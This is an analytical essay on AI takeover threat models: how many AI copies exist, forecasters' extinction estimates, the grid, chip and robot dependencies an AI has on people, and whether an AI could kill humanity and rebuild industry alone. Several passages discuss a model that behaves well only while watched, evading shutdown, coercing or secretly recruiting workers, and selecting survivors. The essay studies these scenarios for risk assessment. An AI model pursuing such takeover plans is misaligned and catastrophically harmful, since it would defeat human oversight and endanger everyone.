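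Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach 10³⁰ FLOP around 2030. But the growth may not last. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that the leading developers have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. They could use up the rest within a few years. After that, for them to keep quadrupling their computing each year, the industry would have to more than double its spending annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

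**Computation needed.** Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second has held up well. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from late 2025, puts the computation OpenAI's GPT-5 needed at roughly 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token (a word or piece of a word). GPT-5 used about 0.8 to 8 million tokens to do the software work that a person does in an eight-hour day. Together these imply between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Chips running a model reach only about 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, so the hardware's theoretical speed must be several times higher than this. More capable models may also need more computation, especially if they reason at length before answering.

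Dividing the computing used in a training run by the computing needed to run one copy is an indirect way to count copies, because companies now have far more computing than any one training run uses. Epoch used a more direct method. It estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day and compared this with what a person gets through, using the software tasks for one comparison and the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, for the other. The combined estimate was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides the available computing by the estimated power of a human brain, gives about 100,000.

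Epoch's figure covers the hardware that OpenAI used to run models in 2025, equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By the end of that year, OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s for all purposes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million. The last two rows of this table scale up Epoch's central estimate in proportion to these totals.

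| Basis of the count | Human-speed workers |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumptions for about 2036 | 300 million |
| Karnofsky's method, largest known training run | 160,000 |
| Epoch's estimate, OpenAI's chips for running models in 2025 | 7 million |
| The same, all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 | 25 million |
| The same, all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 290 million |

So the world already has roughly enough AI chips to run the population that Karnofsky imagined, if the middle of a very wide range is right, but no single developer has close to that many. The copies could also do only the tasks that AI can do. If a system can debug software but can't run a long, secret operation, making 7 million copies of it doesn't give it that ability.

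Other forecasts describe fewer but faster copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the near future, projects that a leading company will run about 1 million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using only 6% of its computing power. That would equal 50 million people working at normal speed. *Counting AGIs* includes some higher estimates, such as perhaps 100 million human equivalents from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

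The argument depends on the copies acting together, which Karnofsky assumed without defending. One commenter asked why they would, since two powerful systems with slightly different goals might fight each other. The commenter also doubted the comparison with revolutions, because people disagree about which side should win a revolution, while almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so has a reason to resist it. Karnofsky replied that the question was outside the argument's scope, but that systems built by similar methods had a reasonable chance of sharing goals.

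Copies of the same model are the easiest case, because they start out identical. But no single family of models has most of the world's computing power. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all of their chips, so another company could cut off the supply. To reach Karnofsky's numbers, a single model family would have to take over rival developers' machines or persuade their models to join. We can't infer from the number of AIs alone how readily trained models do such things, so that has to be tested by experiment.

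### Whether ability turns into power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute that a highly capable AI would therefore gain control. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates a system's intelligence from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They argue that people's power over the world comes from tools, institutions and knowledge built up over centuries, not just from their brains. A clever AI gets such power only as far as people connect it to things that matter. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity, because organisations have to redesign their work, and regulators and insurers hold them back where mistakes are dangerous.

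On this view, a company will not put an AI in charge of something important until it has proved reliable in less important jobs. Systems that pursue their goals in absurd or harmful ways will fail long before that. Narayanan and Kapoor would also rely on ordinary engineering precautions, such as giving each system only the permissions it needs, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs. They want defenders to use AI too. They predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which would weaken the third ability on RAND's list.

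The essay is right that having many copies is not the same as having much power. Karnofsky's 300 million copies could think, write and trade, but whether they could hold territory would depend on what people had let them operate. The essay is less reassuring about a system that behaves well in order to be trusted. A record of good behaviour in minor jobs is good evidence about an honest or clumsy system, but much weaker evidence about a reward-seeking model of the kind Meinke describes, which behaves well as long as it expects somebody to check. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can find and fix, and the disagreement is largely about whether developers can do so.

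Adoption has also been fast in some respects. OpenAI's products reach about a billion people, and Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that using an assistant to write software is different from giving it authority over a power station. But the difference is smaller if the assistant writes the power station's software.

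Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, both then at Harvard, made a different objection in the 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They distinguish short-term skills, such as writing code or finding a weakness in a computer network, from long-term ones, such as leading a company or a country. They expect AI to be far better than people at many short-term tasks, but argue that the world is so unpredictable over longer periods that additional intelligence helps less and less. Chief executives, for example, tend to be cleverer than average but are rarely the cleverest people around.

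Weather forecasting shows how this could work. Suppose forecast errors double every two days. A forecaster who measures today's weather ten times more precisely than a rival can predict about a week further ahead, but has no advantage beyond that. Another tenfold improvement adds only about one more week.

Barak and Edelman conclude that human leaders could keep up with an AI with its own long-term plans by using short-term AI tools for the tasks at which machines excel. For example, a general with a good AI analyst doesn't need to out-calculate an enemy AI. If they are right, developers can get most of the benefits of AI from systems without long-term goals, and those systems would help defend against AIs that have such goals.

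Even if the world is hard to predict, an agent that wants power in ten years does not have to forecast the whole decade. It can win the next contest and then plan again. An agent with a 60% chance in each of 100 equal contests has about a 97% chance of winning more than half. If money, computer access and influence carry over from one contest to the next, short-term skill builds into a long-term advantage, unless one serious defeat is final, for instance because people notice and switch the agent off. Taking over probably involves both kinds of contest, so detecting the agent early is very valuable to people.

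The other part of their argument depends on the tools being loyal. Karnofsky's scenario assumes that the AI systems people use for defence join the revolt. If the leaders' analysts are copies of the rebelling model, the leaders lose that help when they need it. Defenders are in a much better position if their tools come from different developers or are too narrow to have goals. So coordination among AI systems, which Karnofsky assumes, may matter more than how many there are.

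The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published early that year, judged that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. The same article mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. These cases involved damage or attempts at it, and they fit the view that AI can do harm well before it can take over.

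### What forecasters estimate

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put these questions to 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty-nine were experts on various risks, and 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events a year or two ahead. The participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and could win money for being persuasive.

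The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, as the institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

The superforecasters also estimated the chance of a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a few years. They gave 2.13% for AI and 4% for nuclear weapons, but only 0.074% for extinction by nuclear war. So they thought a nuclear catastrophe was about 54 times as likely as nuclear extinction, but an AI catastrophe was only about six times as likely as extinction by AI. Like RAND, they expected nuclear war to leave survivors, but they evidently thought an AI disaster large enough to kill a tenth of humanity had a fair chance of killing everyone.

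These figures are fragile, because people are bad at judging very small probabilities. In the same project's survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An institute employee expected the effect to be smaller among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had measured it. The expert sample was also skewed. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously. Some participants also complained that others had made little effort.

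Beckstead's 15% estimate was conditional on AGI by 2070. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume something similar, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Beckstead's estimate covered more than extinction, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain all of it.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that experts and superforecasters argued for four months without either side materially changing the other's views. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 of the shorter-term questions, whose answers were known by mid-2025, so the results so far don't show which side to trust. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. This is a reason to expect capable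 systems sooner than either group did in 2022, but it doesn't show how easily such systems could overpower people.

In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters, and both groups expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The question was about AI's importance to society, good or bad, so the answers don't estimate extinction risk.

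Some well-known people give much higher estimates than the tournament produced. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance of extinction by AI at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. All three know the technology well, but the article doesn't include a worked scenario for any of their figures, and the figures deserve less weight than the arguments behind them.

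A second project by the institute looked more closely at why people disagree about AI risk. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which includes the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. With 22 participants, the exact figures matter less than the reasons for the disagreement, which the institute describes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

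The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not just a misunderstanding. They also agreed that AI would become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

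They disagreed mainly about what would happen once capable AI existed. They differed on how soon AI would be far better than people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how well society would respond. They also differed on whether killing every human would stay difficult even for a very advanced AI, the question RAND tried to answer.

The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The institute also asked when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. As part of their explanation, some sceptics said that an AI would need strong abilities in the physical world to do severe harm,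 and that many jobs would still require people even after machines had learned most mental work.

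## Industrial facts: what AI depends on people for today

Sceptics who say that an AI could not outlive humanity mostly point to the power supply and the chip factories. An essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, makes this argument in detail. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who wrote that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. The essay replies that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI that killed everybody would also destroy itself, because its computers would soon stop working without people.

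The argument relies on four claims about industry. AI systems run on electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. They also need processors called GPUs, which last about five to seven years. Replacing GPUs takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with only a few important firms at each step, scattered around the world. Much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge that engineers learn on the job and never write down, so other organisations have found it hard to copy.

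The essay also answers several objections. An AI might work out how to do everything itself, but without practice it would be risking its future on skills it couldn't be sure of. Good robot hands wouldn't be enough, because most people have good hands and still can't do most skilled jobs. The AI could practise first, but people would notice an AI making semiconductors much more easily than one lying about its aims. It could force or persuade skilled workers to carry on, but it would need all the relevant ones, in many countries. Finally, an AI might not care whether it survives, but an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize the world's resources. The essay acknowledges, though, that murder-suicide happens among people.

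The answer about practice is weak, because companies want AI to do this work. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra predicts that AI companies, chip factories and the makers of their equipment will race to automate themselves as soon as AI is capable enough. An AI that ran a chip factory for a paying customer would be practicing openly, and few people would take that as a warning. The answer about survival is only partly right, because an impatient agent would care about losing power tomorrow but not about its chips wearing out in six years.

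A commenter on the AI Impacts site agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, and thought the interesting question was how many. The commenter saw no effort in the essay to "think from the AI's perspective", as somebody who wants to solve these problems, and said it therefore missed obvious partial solutions. The commenter suggested imagining that you had the influence people might realistically give an AI in the next decade or two, such as that of a finance chief at a medium-sized technology company, and asking how you could help an AI keep running without people. You could, for example, approve a data centre beside a hydroelectric dam and fill a warehouse with spare parts.

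Other readers replied on LessWrong, where the essay appeared as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). One pointed out that an AI able to kill everybody in an instant would probably already have made itself independent of people. Another worried about a much less capable AI that acts out the part of a villain, seizes data centres and power supplies, and causes a disaster that leaves nobody to do the maintenance it later needs.

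### Electricity

In the United States, about 43,700 people controlled power plants and the flow of electricity in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers* (2026). About 29,800 of them ran non-nuclear plants, 5,200 ran reactors, and 8,600 were dispatchers, who route power through the network, switch lines off for repair and respond to failures before they spread. Plant operators and dispatchers typically need several years of training on site, and a reactor operator's licence is valid at only one plant.

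*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* estimates how long North American power plants would run if these people disappeared. Una wrote it in the early 2000s for The Straight Dope, a question-and-answer column. Una had spent many months in power-plant control rooms and asked other specialists, so the estimates are informed, but they do not come from a study.

| Type of plant | If the staff vanished within hours | If operators had time to prepare and some stayed |
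|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours | 45–60 days on stored coal, or six months or more at reduced output |
| Natural gas | 1–3 days, while pipeline pressure lasts | Hard to sustain, because wells and pipelines need constant work |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more, until refuelling |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part wears out |

Without people, coal plants stop first because no one drives the bulldozers that push coal onto the conveyors. At full output, the coal in the indoor bunkers lasts from 8 hours to more than 24, depending on the plant. In Una's experience, a coal plant's operators also have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. National Geographic says fossil fuel plants can run for 24 hours or less without a continuous fuel supply.

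The grid would fail sooner than many of the power plants connected to it. Una expected scattered blackouts within four to six hours, and most of the United States and Canada to be dark within 24. During the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants went down within a few hours even though operators were trying to contain the failure. One large area in western New York still had power. It would have gone dark too with nobody at work, but operators isolated it and later used it to restart the rest of the grid.

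Coal supplied about half of US electricity when Una wrote and supplies less than a fifth now. Gas has replaced much of it, but gas plants can run only until the pipelines lose pressure. Wind and solar power have grown from almost nothing, but most of the equipment disconnects when the grid fails. So Una's estimate of 24 hours may still be about right for the grid as a whole, but it is probably too short for a data centre with its own dam, or with diesel generators and a full tank.

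The sudden disappearance of everybody is the extreme case. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) looks at a less extreme one, in which a very deadly disease keeps large numbers of people from work. Control-room operators work close together, so one infection can put a whole shift in quarantine, and a company without a plan could run out of operators in a few weeks. Nuclear plants need refuelling every 18 to 24 months, which brings hundreds of specialists together. *Operating the Power Grid During a Pandemic* (Chen, Bryson and colleagues, 2022) also describes control-room operators as highly specialised and hard to replace.

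Power companies have planned for such losses. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, gives examples of staff losses that would lead plants to start housing essential workers on site, such as 40% of control-room operators or 20% of the instruments and controls team. These figures are thresholds for emergency measures, not estimates of when the power would fail. Power companies coped during the COVID-19 pandemic, so there is no modern example of a large grid collapsing for lack of staff.

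Control rooms are also the part of the system an AI could most easily run, since much of the work is reading instruments and adjusting controls. But the 43,700 operators and dispatchers would make up only about 3% of essential energy workers in the United States, who number about 1.3 million, as implied by the figures Mulhall and colleagues use. Most of the others work with fuel, cables and machinery.

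The International Energy Agency counted 76 million energy workers worldwide in 2024, including many who make vehicles or improve buildings. More than half of the 76 million have practical technical jobs, such as electrician, pipefitter or line worker. Around 60% of the companies the agency surveyed reported labour shortages, and the agency found that current uses of AI do little to reduce the need for manual workers. The essay's claim about electricity therefore holds up well, except at small sites with their own supply.

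### Chips

Making an AI processor starts with quartz. A furnace turns it into raw silicon, and a chemical plant purifies the silicon until almost no other atoms remain. Another factory melts the silicon, draws out a single large crystal and slices it into thin discs called wafers. The chip factory then builds circuits on each wafer, layer by layer, in more than a thousand steps over about three months. The key step is *lithography*, in which a machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto the wafer with ultraviolet light. Finally, a packaging plant joins the processor to fast memory chips.

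| Step | Main firms and countries |
|---|---|
| Smelting quartz into raw silicon | Many firms, mostly in China |
| Purifying silicon for chips | Wacker (Germany), Hemlock (United States), Tokuyama (Japan) |
| Making wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan), with others in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea |
| Building the most advanced lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), with mirrors from Zeiss (Germany) |
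| Making leading AI processors | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| Making fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Joining processor and memory | Mainly TSMC |

The essay is right that a few firms dominate many of these steps. ASML is the only company that sells the most advanced lithography machines, and it relies on thousands of suppliers. But an AI wouldn't need the best chips just to survive. Chinese companies make usable AI processors with older lithography machines, although they bought most of those machines from abroad. Using slower chips would remove some of the bottlenecks, but the AI would still depend on a long supply chain.

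Leading chip factories have automated most of the routine handling of wafers. Vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software routes each box. People mainly repair and adjust the machines, track down defects and change the production recipe. TSMC still employs more than 80,000 people, many of them engineers. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee guessed that the remaining factory workers are mostly there because machines break down. Cotra said somebody should research how much of TSMC's physical work is automated.

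Lee and Cotra also debated unwritten skill. Lee thought that if everybody in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra answered that companies will have trained AI on this work by then because automating it is profitable, or that the AI will learn it quickly by reading, experimenting and making mistakes.

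TSMC's first advanced factory in Arizona partly supports both views. The company delayed production by about a year, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, and brought in experienced staff from Taiwan. By early 2025 the factory was making advanced chips. So the skill can be moved within a few years, but in this case people who already had it brought it with them. An AI that had killed those people would have to rely on whatever it had recorded or learned beforehand.

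### Data centres

Inside a data centre, people replace failed processors, memory, power supplies and cables, and maintain the pumps and chillers that keep the machines cool. Even plugging an optical cable back in is difficult for a robot. Mulhall and colleagues report that most data centres had trouble keeping critical operators and technicians before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. In one survey they cite, human error had contributed to more than 70% of outages. Removing people would prevent those errors but leave nobody to fix the remaining faults.

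Meta reported that while it trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 Nvidia H100 processors, unexpected problems interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faulty processors caused 148 of the interruptions, and faults in their memory caused another 72. Software handled nearly all of the restarts, and staff had to intervene substantially only three times. An AI could therefore work around many failures for a while by leaving the broken machines idle.

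These figures also allow a rough check of the five-to-seven-year lifetime. If each of those 220 faults had permanently disabled one processor, the failure rate would be about 9% a year. At that rate, with no replacements, half of the processors would still work after about seven years. The actual time could be longer, because not every fault is permanent, or shorter, because failures tend to become more common as equipment ages.

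Companies also retire processors that still work. The large cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. An AI with no competitors could keep the old ones. If 9% failed each year, a tenth of today's processors would still be running after about 24 years, and an AI that could make do with that many might have decades to learn how to make more. Throughout that time, it would still need power, cooling and something that could do physical maintenance. The limited life of chips is therefore the least urgent problem the essay describes.

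### Robots

If people were gone, robots would have to do the manual work. Humanoid robots attract the most attention because they could use tools and buildings designed for people. In the debate, Cotra made an offhand estimate that production is in the thousands or tens of thousands, and used 10,000 a year as a working figure. Even if each of 10,000 robots could do a skilled worker's job, they would replace less than 0.02% of the 76 million energy workers the IEA reports.

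Humanoid robots can't yet do such jobs. Cotra said today's humanoids aren't very useful, and suspected the software is a bigger problem than the bodies. Lee thought the bodies were a problem too. Robots walk and dance well, but they have trouble picking up an object without crushing it, because human hands have far better touch sensors and finer control. This matters a great deal for maintenance, which involves many connectors, bolts and cables in awkward places.

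Lee also stressed repairs. He contrasted the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that costs perhaps $1 million, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. These figures are illustrative and do not describe a particular product. Frequent repairs make the number of robots built a poor measure of the work they could do. If each robot works for a week and then spends a week in the repair shop, keeping one at work takes two robots, plus the labour and parts for 52 repairs a year. If robots do the repairs, some of the fleet is always busy repairing the rest.

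Factories have used robots simpler than humanoids for decades, and Lee expects these to remain cheaper and more durable for most tasks. A robot bolted to the floor can do most of a job if a person brings it parts and fixes it. Such automation could raise output enormously and still leave people indispensable, so productivity figures alone won't show whether AI is close to managing without them.

### Counting the minimum human workforce

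The *minimum human workforce* is the smallest number of people whose labour a given population of AI systems still needs in order to keep running. No one has published a proper count. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, but says she doesn't know the number and is "craving" a detailed map of the whole production system. Lee also suggested tens of millions, for a future society in which AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions, but then said he wasn't sure whether the answer was millions or hundreds of millions.

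To count the people AI depends on, a researcher would first have to decide how many AI systems must keep running, and for how long. Running one data centre for a month takes plant operators, technicians and perhaps fuel deliveries. Running it for ten years also takes new pumps, transformers and processors. To run it indefinitely, people would also have to staff the mines, the chip factories and the factories that make chipmaking machines. For each of these, the researcher would list the tasks, remove those that AI or existing machines could do, and add up the people needed for the rest.

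Estimates of how many electricity workers AI needs depend heavily on the method. The world's electricity industry employs 22.6 million people, according to IEA figures in Balkan Green Energy News. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and a proportional share of the workforce is about 340,000 people. But the number of workers they depend on must be higher, because a power line needs the same repairs however little of its electricity goes to computers.

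Mulhall and colleagues had the same difficulty when they estimated how many energy workers the United States would need just to keep producing protective masks. Mask production and its supporting services would use about 0.5% of the country's energy. The researchers assumed this would require 1% to 10% of energy workers, or 2 to 20 times the proportional share. The same multipliers would give 0.7 million to 7 million electricity workers for the world's data centres. The multipliers are a judgement, so this range mainly shows how uncertain the answer is.

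An AI might also reorganise industry to need fewer people. It could disconnect the cities, abandon most of the grid and concentrate its computers near a few dams. Today's job counts reflect how companies have organised the work, so they may overstate the number of people an AI would need.

The workers themselves need food, water and medical care. Mulhall and colleagues estimated how many workers the United States would need to meet its population's basic needs in the first three months of an extreme pandemic. Their central estimate is 27 million, with a 90% range of 14 to 48 million. For their lower figure of 14 million, they assume that shops and restaurants close and that doctors postpone non-urgent care. That figure includes 5.7 million people in food and agriculture, 3.3 million in healthcare, 1.6 million in telecommunications and 0.66 million in energy.

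That is about 8% of the US population. Suppose an AI directly needed one million workers, every worker had one dependant, and supplying everyone took the same 8% of the population. The AI would have to keep about 2.4 million people alive, of whom about 190,000 would be growing food and providing other necessities. The real number would be higher, because three months is too short for most machinery to need replacing and a small population can't produce things as efficiently as a large country.

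The workforce would also need successors. The IEA expects two-thirds of the people who join the energy industry by 2035 to replace retirees. The workers couldn't all live in one place, either. Lee gave the example of a mine in Chile where a robot might do 99% of the work but somebody still has to be there for the rest. Overall, tens of millions of people is a reasonable guess for industry as it is now, but a few million would not be surprising for an AI that could reorganise it.

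### Why the number matters

If an AI needed only 1,000 people, it might recruit them in secret, pay them well and house them in a few guarded places. Finding 1,000 willing or easily threatened people among eight billion is not hard. The AI could then let everybody else die without endangering itself. Cotra similarly argues that a small number of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious concern once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people.

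An AI that needed 10 million people would have to keep something like a country running, with farms, hospitals and schools. It couldn't hide that many workers or easily watch them all, and they could strike or sabotage the machines. The greater danger would then be a takeover that works through existing governments and companies.

But an AI's need for a large workforce would do little to protect everyone else. Ten million workers are about one in 820 people alive today, so an AI that could choose who survived could kill more than 99% of humanity and still have the workers it needed.

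The hard part would be choosing which people survive. If RAND's imagined disease struck at random, only about 1,000 of its roughly 820,000 survivors would be among the 10 million people the AI needed. The AI would have to protect its workers beforehand, perhaps with a vaccine, and it would be difficult to vaccinate 10 million people in dozens of countries without anyone noticing. An AI that needed only 1,000 people could hide this much more easily.

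The workers would also have very unequal bargaining power. An AI could replace a striking labourer with almost anybody who could follow instructions through an earpiece, but it couldn't replace a reactor operator or an engineer who services ASML's machines that way. A few thousand specialists could stop production even if the AI needed 10 million people altogether. Their power would shrink as AI learned their jobs, perhaps long before the total number of people it needed fell by much.

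Official forecasts don't predict a rapid fall in the number of workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of US plant operators and dispatchers to drop by only 4% between 2025 and 2035, and the IEA expects the world's energy workforce to grow by 3.4 to 4.6 million by 2035 under current policies. But neither forecast assumes robots that can do general manual work. Cotra doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology works. She also expects a period in which a few people still do odd jobs throughout the system and nobody can tell how replaceable they are. An AI might be unsure too. If it wrongly concluded that it could manage without them, the mistake could kill everybody and then destroy the AI.

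## Engineering arguments: could an AI replace the human workforce

An AI that killed everyone before it could manage without them would still have what people left behind, including rooftop solar panels, warehouses of spare parts and many working processors. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, thinks a capable AI could rebuild an industry from these remains. In 2025 a critic disputed this in the comments on one of Byrnes's essays, but eventually conceded an important point.

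### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

The critic accepted, for the sake of argument, that a misaligned superintelligence might appear in a world much like today's, and that running each copy as capable as a person might take only about one chip. But its robots and chips would depend on human industry, and the critic expected them to stop working within weeks or months if that industry collapsed. An AI starting again would have little computing power and few easily mined ores. The critic thought AIs would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots.

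Byrnes answered with an extreme case in which everyone on Earth dies at the same moment and one AI survives, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip attached to a solar panel and remotely controls two robots. Each additional chip and panel the robots salvage lets the AI run another copy of itself, and the robots can build more robots from salvaged parts to do more physical work.

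Byrnes questioned whether the AI's equipment would break within weeks. Solar cells work for about 30 years, and processors can last for decades if kept cool and free of dust. If one robot fails, another can repair it. The robots don't need good hands, since students have built fingerless, remotely operated robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal.

The critic replied that the power stations would fail and leave the AI without electricity within two weeks. Byrnes said he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need the grid. Many home solar systems shut down in a blackout, but a resourceful engineer could rewire one with car batteries and other common parts. The critic had not realised that the AI was off the grid, and agreed that in this case it could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly.

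Byrnes's argument shows only that the failure of the grid would not by itself be fatal to an AI that had computers and robots with their own power supply. So killing everyone would not necessarily be suicide for an AI. But Byrnes assumes several things that would determine whether the AI recovered.

**Robot skill.** A person operated those $20,000 robots, in a kitchen stocked by other people. To build a third robot, the first two would have to pull motors out of cars or factory machines, cut and join metal, and wire together electronics not designed to work together. A brilliant operator could partly make up for clumsy hands, but with only two robots it couldn't risk many accidents. Byrnes's case also includes no survivors who might smash the panels.

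Byrnes expects future AI to need much less computing than today's systems do. Otherwise, an AI would need more hardware to start with. An Nvidia H100 processor draws up to 700 watts, or about 17 kilowatt-hours a day. In a moderately sunny place, supplying that takes roughly ten rooftop panels, plus batteries for the night. An H100 also has only 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fills about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each, so just loading it would take 13 H100s, and powering them would take about 130 panels. The AI could still run without a grid, but it would need a small solar farm and somebody to maintain it.

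Byrnes granted that a growing population of AIs would need a long time before it could run a chip industry, but thought it would have that time. He also suggested that the AIs could make chips more simply than people do, using *electron-beam lithography*, which draws circuits directly with a beam of electrons. According to Byrnes, this method can draw finer detail than the most advanced ultraviolet machines and the equipment is far easier to build, but it is too slow for any company to use in mass production. AIs in no hurry could make up for the slow speed by filling square kilometres of warehouses with these machines. That would remove one of the worst bottlenecks in chipmaking, but the AIs would still have to purify silicon, make the chemicals, carry out hundreds of other steps and keep millions of vacuum pumps running.

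### When robots break down

Whether the AI has enough time depends partly on how long its robots last. The calculation below is hypothetical and does not come from any of these works.

Suppose the robots could double their number every three months if none of them ever failed. Going from 2 robots to a million takes about 19 doublings, or a little under 5 years. Now suppose that robots fail at random and last L months on average. The population then grows each month at the rate

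r = (ln 2)/3 − 1/L

and the time it takes to go from 2 to a million is ln(500,000)/r months.

| Average working life | Time from 2 robots to a million |
|---|---|
| No failures | 4.7 years |
| 24 months | 5.8 years |
| 12 months | 7.4 years |
| 6 months | 17 years |
| 5 months | 35 years |
| Less than about 4.3 months | Never, because the population shrinks |

The limit is 4.3 months because doubling every three months means that each working robot builds a new one every 4.3 months on average. A robot that lasts less than that usually fails before replacing itself. Close to the limit, small differences in reliability greatly change how long growth takes. The timing of failures also matters. If every robot lasted exactly six months, so that none failed early, the same growth would take about nine and a half years instead of 17.

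Starting with only two robots would also be risky. In this model, the chance that the whole population dies out is (4.3/L)ⁿ, where L is the average life of a robot in months and n is the number of robots at the start. If robots last six months on average, an AI that starts with two has about a 52% chance of losing them all before their numbers build up. If it starts with ten, the chance is about 4%. An AI that planned ahead would therefore start with a few dozen robots in several places, which is still a small number.

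Doubling every three months is probably optimistic. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) lists cases in which a war or other shock forced an industry to expand quickly. The fastest was American synthetic rubber in the Second World War, whose output grew 4.65-fold a year, doubling about every five and a half months. That industry had government money and human workers. If robots could double only that fast, each would have to last about eight months for the population to grow at all.

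Parts are another limit. The scarcest components Denain and Rivière found are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The humanoid they costed needs six of one type and four of another. A million such robots would use about two years of the world's current output of both types. An AI could salvage many reducers from existing machines, or design cruder robots that don't need them, but it would eventually have to make gears.

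### Closure: making every part

Engineers who wanted factories on the Moon studied this problem long before misaligned AI was a common concern. In 1979 a NASA working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells there, starting with 100 tons of machinery. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the estimate that ordinary machinery would need 6,000 years, while machinery that first made copies of itself would need less than 20.

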